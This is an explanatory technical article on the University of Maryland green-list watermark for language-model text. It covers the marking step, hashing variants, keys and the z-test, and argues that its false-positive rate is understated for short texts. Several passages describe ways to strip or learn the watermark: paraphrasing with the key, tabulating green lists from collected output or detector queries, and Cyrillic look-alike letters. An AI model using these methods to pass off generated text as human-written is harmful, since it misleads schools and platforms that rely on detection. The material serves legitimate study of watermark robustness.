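# The Kirchenbauer green-list watermark for language models and its false-positive guarantees

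## How the green-list watermark marks text

The green-list watermark marks text from a language model so that a computer can recognise it later but a reader sees nothing unusual. Before each word, the method pseudorandomly splits the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then raises the odds of the green words. A watermarked model therefore uses more green words than a person writing without knowledge of the lists, who uses them at roughly the rate chance predicts. Anyone who can rebuild the lists can count the surplus. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed the scheme in January 2023 in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*.

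Kirchenbauer and colleagues had several uses in mind for the watermark. Social media platforms could look for automated accounts that run scams or try to sway elections. Schools could check essays and programming assignments. Companies that train models on web pages could filter out generated text, which often makes worse training material than human writing. A false positive, meaning a human text that the detector flags as watermarked, may seriously harm a student, though it matters very little to a company cleaning its training data. Detectors that work without a watermark look for statistical patterns in machine prose, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned that these detectors could wrongly flag people who write in unusual ways, including non-native speakers. They designed the watermark to make false positives improbable "regardless of the writing patterns of any given human".

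The scheme has become a reference design. Programmers can switch it on in Transformers, a widely used library for running language models, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains, and *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) includes it among three representative watermark families. Anthropic's model Claude instead uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method, which Anthropic adopted to comply with the EU AI Act, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). SynthID-Text changes only the source of the random numbers that settle the choice between words, whereas the green-list method changes the words' probabilities.

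### One step of generation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vocabularies typically held 50,000 tokens or more when the scheme appeared, and many are now much larger. Qwen3-8B, the model that *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (Ceppi and Sanchez, 2026) uses, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

To choose the next token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities (multinomial sampling) or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). It appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

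The watermark acts between the logits and the softmax. In the original experiments one step ran as follows:

1. The model computes its logits from the prompt and everything it has written so far.
2. A hash function combines the previous token with the key, a number that the operator chooses once. A hash function is a fixed recipe that returns a number with no visible relation to its input, and the same input always returns the same number.
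3. That number becomes the seed of a pseudorandom number generator, whose output looks random although the seed fixes all of it.
4. The generator shuffles the vocabulary. The first part of the shuffled list, a share γ of the whole, becomes the green list, and the rest becomes the red list.
5. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
6. Softmax and sampling follow as usual.

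The model needs no retraining because the program changes only its output scores. The developers suggest γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 as defaults in their code's README, a copy of which is available at Ecosyste.ms' *lm-watermarking*.

Write lₖ for the logit of token k and qₖ for its probability under the watermark. Then

qₖ = exp(lₖ + δ) / D, if token k is green

qₖ = exp(lₖ) / D, if token k is red

where D is the sum of exp(lᵢ + δ) over all green tokens plus the sum of exp(lᵢ) over all red ones. The rule is easier to read in terms of the original probabilities. If the unmarked model gives the green tokens a total probability of G, the watermark raises the chance of a green token from G to

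e^δ · G / (1 + (e^δ − 1) · G).

With δ = 2, the watermark multiplies each green token's probability relative to any red token's by e^δ, or about 7.4. Whether this changes the text depends on how the model originally distributed probability among the tokens.

The table shows how the watermark affects two sentence openings that Anthropic uses to explain its own watermark. Many words could follow "The weather today was cold and", but only "Mathematica" is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Each opening has four candidate tokens with invented logits. Two of the four are green, which adds δ = 2 to their logits.

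| Opening | Candidate | Logit | Colour | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The weather today was cold and" | grey | 3.0 | red | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| | overcast | 3.0 | green | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| | damp | 2.6 | red | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| | windy | 2.6 | green | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| "…was called Principia" | Mathematica | 10.0 | red | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| | and | 3.0 | green | 0.0009 | 0.0067 |
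| | in | 3.0 | red | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| | by | 2.6 | green | 0.0006 | 0.0045 |

In the weather sentence, the chance of a green token rises from 0.50 to 0.88, and the text is no worse for it because "overcast" works as well as "grey". In the Newton sentence, the green tokens gain the same factor of 7.4, but their probability was close to zero to begin with, so the model still writes the red token "Mathematica" about 99 times in 100. If the shuffle had put "Mathematica" on the green list, its probability would have risen from 0.998 to about 0.999. The model almost always writes the same word either way, so the word's colour depends only on the shuffle, as it would in human text.

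### The hard version, and what a stronger bias costs

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the idea with a simpler "hard" watermark. It splits the vocabulary into two equal halves and samples only from the green one, which amounts to letting δ grow without limit. Every token in the output is then green. This causes problems when one token is almost certain to come next. In many collections of text, "Barack" is almost always followed by the token "Obama", which the hard rule may forbid. Since the green list depends only on the key and the previous token, a key that makes "Obama" red after "Barack" does so every time, and the model can never write the name. The "soft" watermark uses a finite δ, so the model can still choose a red token if its logit is far enough above those of the green tokens. Under greedy decoding, the model chooses the highest-scoring red token when its logit exceeds that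 of the best green token by more than δ.

Ceppi and Sanchez tested several values of δ between the two extremes. They had Qwen3-8B continue 500 web texts and scored the results by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a second, larger model. Without a watermark, the perplexity was about 5.4. With γ = 0.25, it rose by 0.25 at δ = 1, 1.34 at δ = 2, 6.91 at δ = 5 and 11.2 at δ = 10. Operators therefore have good reason to keep δ near 2, where predictable text is only weakly watermarked.

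### Predictable text

Such text is usually called low-entropy text, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two examples, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and the opening of a standard programming loop. In both, the first few tokens almost completely determine the rest. A person and a machine would write the same thing, so no one could tell from the words which of them wrote it, and forcing a different word would spoil the text.

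To put a number on this, the group defined a quantity that they named spike entropy. For a probability vector p and a constant m it is

S(p, m) = Σ pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is smallest, at 1/(1 + m), when a single token holds all the probability, and close to 1 when thousands of tokens share it equally. The constant depends on the settings of the watermark: m = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ). The group then proved that the expected share of green tokens in a watermarked text is at least

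γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ) × S,

with S the average spike entropy over the text. The proof treats every green list as a fresh random draw, although the lists that a program uses are only pseudorandom.

For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the factor in front of S is 0.88 and S cannot fall below 0.57. The guaranteed share of green tokens therefore ranges from 0.50, the share expected in unmarked text, to 0.88. In the paper's experiments, OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, continued about 500 news articles by 200 tokens each. Spike entropy averaged 0.807, for which the theorem gives a lower bound of 142.2 green tokens out of 200. The actual average was 159.5, but some texts fell well short of that. One prompt came from a sports report that the model had apparently memorised, and the model reproduced the published wording with or without the watermark. The spike entropy of that passage was 0.58, close to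 the minimum of 0.57.

Some kinds of writing are low in entropy throughout, which weakens the watermark. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (June 2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues compared news and encyclopedia articles with medical papers, patents, legal texts and computer code. Code took the weakest watermark, which they attributed to its strict syntax. Legal text, which is heavily formatted, also took a relatively weak one. Vicuna, a version of llama further trained to follow instructions, took a weaker watermark than llama itself on every kind of text, and the group doubled δ to 4 when they used Vicuna in an experiment with human volunteers. Short factual answers to quiz questions carried hardly any watermark.

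Low entropy mainly causes missed detections. It also affects false positives, because low-entropy text such as stock phrases and boilerplate is the most likely to recur, in human writing as much as in a model's.

### Which tokens fix the green list

The context width, h, is the number of preceding tokens the hash uses. The original experiments used h = 1. With h = 0, the hash does not depend on the context, so every position uses the same fixed green list. Zhao and colleagues later adopted this design.

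When only the previous token determines the green list (h = 1), there are only as many lists as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and an outsider can learn them. Someone who collects enough watermarked text can tabulate what follows the word "the" and see which tokens appear less often than expected. An attacker with access to the detector would have to submit on the order of |V|^(1+h) tokens to recover every list by brute force, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion tokens at h = 1 and about 3 × 10²³ at h = 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues thought the attack conceivable at h = 1, at least for part of the lists.

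Edits damage the watermark more when the context is wide. If the hash uses all h preceding tokens, changing one token in the finished text gives each of the next h positions a new and unrelated green list, which removes the watermark there. The group first advised keeping h at 2 or 3 for this reason. In the June paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared several ways of turning a wide context into a seed, some of which depend on only one of its tokens. In the formulas below, each token stands for its number in the vocabulary, x₁ is the token just before the current position, xₕ is the one furthest back, s is the key, and P is a pseudorandom function on whole numbers.

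| Variant | Seed | Tokens that determine the green list |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | P(s · (x₁ + … + xₕ)) | all h preceding tokens, in any order |
| Skip | P(s · xₕ) | only the token h places back |
| Min | the smallest of P(s · x₁), …, P(s · xₕ) | whichever preceding token gives the smallest value |
| Self-hash (with Min) | the Min seed multiplied by P(k), separately for each candidate k | the preceding token that gives the smallest value, together with the candidate itself |

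At h = 1 the first three variants are the same. At h = 4 they differ in which contexts produce the same green list. If the last four tokens are "cold", "and", "very" and "wet", additive hashing produces the same list for them in any order, because a sum ignores order. Replacing any of the four almost always changes the list. Skip hashing uses "cold" and ignores the other three. Min hashing uses only the token with the smallest hash value. If that token is "very", the green list is the same for every four-token context in which "very" has the smallest hash value.

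The hashing scheme matters for counting because, under one key, a token scored against the same green list twice has the same colour both times. With additive hashing at h = 4, a colour normally repeats only when a run of five tokens repeats. With skip and min hashing, it can repeat when only the token that supplied the seed and the token being scored recur, regardless of the tokens between them. Min hashing also makes neighbouring positions share lists. Two successive four-token windows share three tokens, so if all five tokens involved are different, there is a three in five chance that a shared token has the smallest hash value and both positions use the same list.

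With self-hashing, a token's colour depends on the token itself as well as the context. For each candidate k, the program multiplies the seed from the context by the hash of k, shuffles the vocabulary with the result, and checks whether k lands in the green part. If it does, k joins the green list and receives the bias δ. This makes the pattern harder for an outsider to uncover, as if the context were one token wider. The January paper contained an earlier version for greedy decoding. That version hashes the candidate together with each of the h preceding tokens and uses the smallest result to determine the candidate's colour, so the candidate also influences which preceding token is used. It tries candidates from most to least likely and takes the first green one. If it finds none before the next candidate's logit is more than δ below the top, it writes the most likely token, even though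 that token is red.

Shuffling the whole vocabulary once per candidate is slow, so the June version tries only the 40 candidates with the highest logits. Ceppi and Sanchez replaced the shuffle with a separate pseudorandom number for each token, and their program colours the token green if its number is below γ. The green list then has γ|V| tokens only on average, but self-hashing over the full vocabulary runs more than 6,000 times faster than with shuffles. In the README preserved by Ecosyste.ms, the Maryland group recommends self-hashing with the min rule and h = 4.

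### Keys, and what a detector needs

An operator can run the watermark in public or private mode. In public mode, everyone knows the hash function, the random number generator and any key, so a newspaper or school can test texts on its own computers. The same knowledge also helps people remove the mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe how someone with the key could have a second model paraphrase the text while subtracting δ from the green logits, until the share of green tokens is exactly what chance would give.

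In private mode, the operator keeps the key secret and computes the seed with a cryptographic function, such as the block cipher AES or the hash function SHA-3. Outsiders can then test a text only through the operator's service, and the operator has to watch for people who submit many small variations of one text to find out which words are green. AI companies have so far preferred secrecy for their own watermarks. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that most people cannot test for the signal in Claude's text and that the laboratories tightly control detectors and keys. Anthropic has promised a detection service. The Maryland group's code comes with a default key, 15,485,863, the millionth prime number. Anyone can look it up, and the developers advise against using it in a real deployment.

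The detector repeats steps 2 to 4 of the generation procedure at every position in the text and checks whether the token there is green. It needs the key, the hashing variant, h and γ. It also needs the same kind of number generator, because according to the README, graphics cards and ordinary processors produce different sequences from the same seed. Finally, it needs the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the hash uses token numbers, and splitting the text differently gives different numbers. For example, "Lighthouse" is two tokens in the tokenizer that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, but nine if someone replaces the "i" and the "s" with Cyrillic letters that look the same.

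The detector does not need the language model's parameters or the original prompt. Except at the first few words, the text contains every token that went into each hash, so a third party can check a document with little computation. The detector does not need δ either, so an operator can use a strong bias for prose and a weak one for code, or watermark only the output of accounts that behave suspiciously, without changing the detector. In text produced without a watermarked model, the green count depends only on the words, the key, γ and the hashing variant.

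## The z-test and the false-positive rate it promises

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a one-proportion z-test, a standard method for comparing an observed share with an expected one, to decide whether a green count is too high to be chance. The detector flags a text if its z-score is above 4. They give this rule a false-positive rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, so it would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

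### The null hypothesis

The test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that is kept unless the data make it implausible. The 2023 paper states it as: "The text sequence is generated with no knowledge of the red list rule." Human writing normally satisfies this, and so does most machine writing. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes text from an unwatermarked model, or from a model with a different watermark, among the texts that the detector should not flag. A flag is therefore evidence of one particular watermark, and an essay from a model without that watermark should pass as easily as one that a student wrote.

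Later papers state the hypothesis in terms of probability. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), the null hypothesis is that the text is independent of the key. *GaussMark* (2025) uses the same condition and explains why it should not assume anything about how people write. If the null hypothesis were that the text came from the unwatermarked model, the test could reject it and flag a person just because their writing differed enough from the model's.

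### From a green count to a rate

Let T be the number of tokens the detector scores, and g the number of those that are green. The calculation depends on five assumptions, each of which can fail in practice.

1. The pseudorandom lists behave like random ones. The key and the text completely determine every green list, so nothing is random once the operator has chosen a key. The calculation treats each list as a fresh random draw in which every token has probability γ of being green. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, justify this on cryptographic grounds: without the key, no efficient program can distinguish the output of a good pseudorandom function from true randomness.

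2. The text does not depend on the key. Suppose that the writer chooses token k with probability pₖ. If the choice has nothing to do with the lists, the chosen token is green with probability Σ pₖ · γ. The probabilities pₖ add up to 1, so the result is γ for every writer. Over T tokens, the expected green count is γT.

3. The colours are independent of one another. The colour of one token has variance γ(1 − γ). Variances add up only when the terms are uncorrelated, and in that case the green count has variance Tγ(1 − γ). The words themselves may depend on each other as much as they like. After "Isaac" a writer will probably put "Newton", but if every position has a fresh list, the earlier words and colours give no hint of whether "Newton" is green.

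4. The green count is nearly normal. The z-score measures how far the count lies above its expected value, in standard deviations:

   z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent terms of this kind approximately follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. The area under that curve above z = 4 is 0.0000317, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues round to 3 × 10⁻⁵. They use only the upper end of the curve because a shortage of green tokens does not indicate a watermark.

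5. The detector runs one test. It scores one text, chosen in advance, under one key. Anyone who tries several keys or passages and reports the highest score has several chances of a false positive. For a detector with several keys, the group recommends a correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted rate by the number of tests.

The 2023 paper does not list these assumptions individually. Li and colleagues note that it is one of several papers that directly assume a distribution for the final statistic. Their own version states the conditions on the lists and the writer explicitly and gives a general threshold for long texts. For the green-list watermark, that threshold is γT plus the desired number of standard deviations, as in the z-test.

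For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected green count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or 7.07, so a text needs at least 129 green tokens to score above 4. With γ = 0.25, the expected count is 50, the standard deviation is 6.12, and the text needs at least 75 green tokens. The table lists z-scores for γ = 0.5 and the probability, under the normal approximation, that unmarked text scores at least that high. Exact binomial probabilities differ somewhat, especially for short texts.

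| Green tokens out of 200 | z-score | Probability in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 | 1 in 2 |
| 110 | 1.41 | 1 in 13 |
| 120 | 2.83 | 1 in 430 |
| 126 | 3.68 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 129 | 4.10 | 1 in 49,000 |

The order of green and red tokens doesn't affect the score, and a test that looked at more than the number of green tokens would gain nothing. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) compared eight general tests on three other watermarks. They left out the green-list method because each token is only green or red, so all the tests would have reduced to counting.

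Independence is the assumption with the most known exceptions. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) lists repeated contexts, reused hashes, key collisions and imperfect pseudorandom functions among the things that can invalidate the calculation. The lists themselves also break independence, because the shuffle makes exactly γ|V| tokens green, so if one token on a list is green, the others are slightly less likely to be. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that this makes earlier tests approximate, and it colours each token separately so that an exact binomial test applies. For a real vocabulary the difference is tiny, since the correlation between two different tokens on the same list is −1/(|V| − 1), or about −0.00002 for 50,000 tokens.

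Even when all five assumptions hold, 3 in 100,000 is only the rate at which the detector flags unmarked texts. The probability that a flagged text is unmarked also depends on what share of the tested texts carry the watermark and how often the detector catches those that do.

### Why writing style should not matter

The writer's habits affect the calculation only through the probabilities pₖ, which drop out of the sum. Each token is green with probability γ even if the writer has a small vocabulary, favours short sentences or follows a template. All the randomness comes from the key. This is the basis for the group's claim that false positives are improbable whatever a person's writing patterns.

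Detectors that assess the prose itself have no such protection. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that seven widely used detectors classified more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, as machine-written, but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Word choice was part of the reason. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT rewrote them with vocabulary closer to a native speaker's, and more of the American essays after it simplified their vocabulary. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review focused on medical students, found a median false-positive rate of 55.7% for non-native speakers and 3.2% for native speakers across six experimental studies. According to *The Misclassification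 of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, replied to the early findings that it saw a significant difference only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words.

The false-positive rates of such detectors vary widely. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed, and the rates ranged from 0.0% to 100%. They also tested a professionally edited version of each manuscript, which changed the style but kept the author and content the same. Editing raised the false-positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. A school that uses such a detector has to know how it performs on the kind of writing its students produce. Editing would also change a manuscript's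 green count, because the new words may have different colours, but the expected share of green tokens would stay at γ.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described one way that writing habits can still matter. A repeated sequence keeps its colours, so a person who writes "Barack Obama" often enough could exceed the threshold if "Obama" is green after "Barack". They therefore suggested counting each sequence only once. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) confirms that repetition in human text raises the false-positive rate. This slightly weakens the contrast with other detectors. Park and colleagues name increased repetition as a common feature of non-native writing, so a watermark detector that counts every repeat may also put the writers whom other detectors misjudge at greater risk of a false positive.

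### What the 2023 paper proves

The paper's main theorem, Theorem 4.2, uses spike entropy to give a minimum for the expected number of green tokens in watermarked text and a maximum for the variance of that number. If b is the minimum expected share of green tokens, the variance is at most Tb(1 − b). These bounds help estimate how many watermarked texts the detector will miss.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used both results to estimate the power of the test for γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and 200 tokens. For texts of average entropy, the guaranteed mean count is 142.2 green tokens, with a standard deviation of at most 6.41. The detection threshold is about 128 green tokens, so under a normal approximation with these values, 98.6% of watermarked texts would exceed it. In the experiment, the detector caught 98.4%.

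The close match is partly luck, because the true average was well above the guaranteed minimum. When the group put that average, 159.5, into the same formula, the predicted share of missed texts fell to 5.3 × 10⁻⁷, which they called a realistic approximation. The detector missed 1.6%, about 30,000 times the predicted share. The formula describes texts of average entropy, and most of the missed texts had low entropy. When the group set aside the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy, the detector missed none of the remaining 375. A normal curve with the right average can evidently be very wrong about rare events when the texts differ from one another, and human texts also differ in many ways.

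The theorem gives no comparable guarantee about false positives. With δ = 0, which means no watermark, its formulas reduce to an expected count of at least γT and a variance of at most Tγ(1 − γ). These agree with the values in the z-test, but they do not determine how often extreme counts occur. Given only the mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality guarantees that at most 1 in 17 unmarked texts (about 6%) reaches a z-score of 4, whereas the paper gives a rate of 0.003%. The lower figure relies on the normal approximation, for which the paper gives no error bound.

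False-positive guarantees can be proved if the assumptions are explicit. Wang and Li (2026) prove one in *ByteMark* for a related watermark that gives each byte of the text a score between 0 and 1 instead of colouring tokens. They assume a fixed text, an ideal pseudorandom function and a detector that counts each combination of context and byte once. From these assumptions they derive the exact distribution of the total score at every length, which approaches a normal distribution only as the text gets long.

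### The test on human text

The 2023 paper also measured false positives directly, using news articles from C4, a large collection of web pages. The researchers cut about 200 tokens off the end of each article, had the model continue it, and used the original ending as the human text for comparison. The results for ordinary random sampling were as follows:

| δ | γ | Number of texts | False-positive rate at z > 4 | Watermarked texts caught at z > 4 | Watermarked texts caught at z > 5 |
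|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 506 | 0.0 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 506 | 0.0 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 507 | 0.0 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 505 | 0.0 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 504 | 0.0 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 503 | 0.0 | 100% | 99.8% |

Six more runs used beam search, a method that develops several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Their false-positive rates were also 0.0. The paper's main text says that no false positives occurred in any run shown in the tables, but the caption says that there was at most one per run. One error in 500 is a rate of 0.002, which also rounds to 0.0 at one decimal place. The caption may cover more runs than the table, since it also mentions a setting with δ = 10 that has no row there.

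500 texts are far too few to test a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. If the true rate were 0.6%, a run of 500 would still produce no false positives about one time in twenty. Zero false positives therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.6%, nearly 200 times the paper's rate. A single false positive would raise this limit to about 0.9%. It would also be mildly surprising, because at the paper's rate only 1.6% of such runs would contain one.

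Combining the runs helps less than it seems to. The detector does not use δ, so runs with the same γ repeat nearly the same test if they used the same articles. Even if all 6,006 texts in the twelve runs were independent, zero errors would only put the false-positive rate below 0.05%, a limit about 16 times the promised rate.

The paper reports two other results for unmarked text from language models. Two models without a watermark answered 50,000 quiz questions, and their average z-scores were −0.007 and 0.008. These averages support the expected count of γT but reveal little about extreme scores. In the appendix, one sample output without a watermark scored 3.68. In a text of exactly 200 tokens, that means 126 green ones, three short of a false positive. By the normal curve, there was about a 6% chance that at least one of the 507 unmarked outputs in that run would score so high. That is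 too likely to count against the formula, but it shows that a table showing no false positives can leave out scores just below the threshold.

Lower thresholds are easier to check because unmarked texts exceed them more often. Wang and Li used their byte-based detector to score 1,000 human texts from C4 under five different keys, counting each combination once, which removes most of the trouble from repetition. Of the 5,000 scores, 2.02% were above 2 and 0.12% above 3, close to the 2.28% and 0.135% that the normal curve predicts. This agreement is good evidence for the formula in that range under these conditions. No score was above 4, but the curve predicts only 0.16 such scores out of 5,000, so the sample is too small to test that threshold.

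At the promised rate, a detector would produce an average of one false positive per 32,000 or so unmarked texts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than promised, a study would need about 95,000 unmarked texts with no false positives. Measuring the rate to within roughly 10% would take about 100 false positives, which would require more than 3 million texts. Later researchers ran about a million detections, enough to expect about 30 false positives at this threshold.

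## Short texts and extreme scores, where the normal curve misleads

The normal approximation is the easiest of the five assumptions to drop. If the colours are independent, the green count follows the binomial distribution exactly, and a computer can evaluate that as easily as the normal distribution. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) proposed this replacement in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* because the normal assumption fails for short or repetitive texts. The exact test fixes the problem for short texts, but repetition also breaks independence, which it still assumes. On Wikipedia articles, the new test therefore brought the measured false-positive rate closer to the promised one but did not match it.

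### The exact test

Suppose that each of T tokens is green with probability γ, independently of the others. Any particular sequence of colours with k green tokens has probability γᵏ(1 − γ)^(T−k), and there are C(T, k) such sequences, the number of ways to choose k positions out of T. The p-value of a text with s green tokens is the probability that unmarked text has s or more:

P(S ≥ s) = Σ C(T, k) · γᵏ(1 − γ)^(T−k), summed from k = s to T,

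which equals I_γ(s, T − s + 1).

The symbol I stands for the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistical software includes. It equals the integral of t^(s−1)(1 − t)^(T−s) from 0 to γ, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1. It gives the same answer as the sum because we can model the colouring by giving each token a random number between 0 and 1 and making the token green if its number is below γ. The text then has at least s green tokens exactly when the s-th smallest of the T numbers is below γ, and this s-th smallest number follows the beta distribution with parameters s and T − s + 1.

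Fernandez and colleagues give this formula correctly but mistakenly describe it as the probability of a score "higher than s", when the formula also counts a score of exactly s. The difference is large on a short text. For 15 green tokens out of 25 with γ = 0.25, the formula gives 21 in 100,000, while the probability of more than 15 is 4 in 100,000.

### How far off the normal curve is

Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that the watermark is detectable in as few as 25 tokens. With γ = 0.25, a text of that length has an expected green count of 6.25 and a standard deviation of 2.17, so it needs 15 green tokens to score above 4. The exact probability of 15 or more is 0.000215, nearly seven times the promised rate of about 3 in 100,000.

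The table gives the exact false-positive rate of the rule z > 4 at several lengths, assuming independent colours. The normal curve predicts 3.2 per 100,000 at every length.

| Tokens | Green tokens needed, γ = 0.25 | False positives per 100,000 texts | Green tokens needed, γ = 0.5 | False positives per 100,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 42 | cannot reach 4 | 0 |
| 25 | 15 | 21 | 23 | 1.0 |
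| 50 | 25 | 12 | 40 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 43 | 6.4 | 71 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 75 | 6.2 | 129 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 305 | 4.8 | 564 | 2.9 |

With γ = 0.5, the false-positive rate stays within the nominal rate at every length shown, but with γ = 0.25, the developers' suggested default, it exceeds the nominal rate at every length. For γ = 0.25, it is about twice the nominal rate at 200 tokens, the length used in the original experiments, and still about one and a half times the nominal rate at 1,000 tokens. Runs of 500 human texts were much too small to reveal this excess.

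The reason is skew. In the 25-token example, the count can fall at most 2.9 standard deviations below its average, because a text cannot have fewer than zero green tokens, but it can rise 8.7 standard deviations above. The upper tail is therefore longer than the lower one, and the detector looks only at the upper tail. The bell curve is symmetric, so it makes high counts look rarer than they are. The skewness of the binomial distribution is

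(1 − 2γ) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is 0.23 for this example and 0.08 for 200 tokens. A text has to be four times as long to halve it, so the error fades slowly.

When γ = 0.5, the skewness is zero, and the remaining error in the normal approximation favors the writer because it overstates the chance of very high green counts. The normal curve has no upper limit, but a text of T tokens can't have more than T green ones. If all 36 tokens in a text are green, its z-score is 6. The probability of a score this high is about 1 in a billion under the normal curve, but the true figure is 1 in 69 billion.

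This is consistent with the central limit theorem. The theorem implies that the difference between the true and approximate probabilities shrinks as the text gets longer, but it doesn't limit their ratio at a given length. For 15 green tokens out of 25, the difference is less than 0.0002. That would be negligible near the middle of the curve, but at a z-score of 4 the approximate probability is itself only about 0.00003.

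### The example on the first page of the 2023 paper

The normal curve's error grows with the score. The first figure in the 2023 paper shows a watermarked passage of 36 tokens, 28 of them green, where nine would be expected by chance. The reported z-score is 7.4 and the reported p-value is 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 17 trillion. In the caption, the researchers write that this makes them "extremely certain" that a machine wrote the text.

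The z-score should be slightly lower. The standard deviation for 36 tokens at γ = 0.25 is √6.75, or 2.60, so 28 green tokens give (28 − 9) / 2.60 = 7.3. Under the normal curve, the probability of a score at least that high is 1.3 × 10⁻¹³. The exact binomial probability is 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 22 billion, which is more than 700 times the printed probability. Most of the discrepancy comes from the normal approximation, and only a factor of about two comes from the z-score.

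The exact test still flags this text. At a permitted false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, it requires at least 21 green tokens out of 36, and this text has 28. The exact test's probability of 1 in 22 billion also makes coincidence very unlikely. But the printed p-value is still wrong as a measure of confidence, and comparing such values or combining them across several texts would carry the error over.

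Operators who want very low false-positive rates have to set their thresholds in this part of the curve. *WaterSeeker* (2024), a method for finding watermarked passages inside long documents, tests many segments of each document, so it limits each test to a false-positive rate of 1 in a million. It uses precomputed binomial thresholds for segments shorter than 200 tokens and the normal threshold, z = 4.75, for the rest. This works for γ = 0.5, the value in its experiments, because the exact rate at 200 tokens is 0.9 in a million. With γ = 0.25, the same threshold would give 2.2 in a million, so 200 tokens would be too early to switch to the normal curve.

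### Thresholds for short texts

In their June 2023 follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured the z-score threshold needed for a false-positive rate of 0.1% at each text length. Under the normal curve, it would be 3.09 at every length. Short texts needed a threshold closer to 4, which the group described as a slight violation of the normal assumption. For longer texts, the threshold settled near 3.09, provided that the detector ignored repeated sequences.

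The binomial distribution gives similar values for the short texts. With γ = 0.25 and 10 tokens, seven or more green tokens occur by chance in 0.35% of texts, and eight or more in 0.04%. To keep the false-positive rate at or below 0.1%, a detector must therefore require eight green tokens, which is a z-score of 4.02. With 25 tokens it must require 14, a z-score of 3.58. Both are more than slightly above the normal curve's threshold of 3.09. At 10 tokens, a detector that used 3.09 would flag every text with seven or more green tokens, producing three and a half times as many false positives as intended.

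Part of the gap arises because green tokens come in whole numbers. The possible false-positive rates for a short text are far apart, so a detector that must not exceed its limit often has to settle for a rate well below it. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) gives a small example for a watermark that carries a message and decodes each bit by majority vote. With eight votes, a unanimous result has a two-sided p-value of 0.0078, and a seven-to-one result has a p-value of 0.07. No result falls between these, so a test at the 1% level can accept only unanimous votes.

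Watermarks with continuous scores avoid these jumps. In *TextSeal* (2026), the total score of an unmarked text of T tokens follows a gamma distribution, so the operator can set a threshold that gives exactly the desired false-positive rate. Wang and Li's byte scores have the same advantage. They are also spread evenly over their range, so their total is symmetric and needs no skew correction.

### What the exact test costs

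A detector with an exact threshold misses more watermarked texts than one whose threshold comes from the normal approximation. To keep the false-positive rate at or below 3 in 100,000 for 25 tokens and γ = 0.25, it must require 17 green tokens instead of 15. Suppose each token of a watermarked text is green with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The detector would then catch 90% of such texts with a threshold of 15 but only 68% with a threshold of 17. The normal approximation therefore makes the claim that 25 tokens are enough for detection look stronger than it is.

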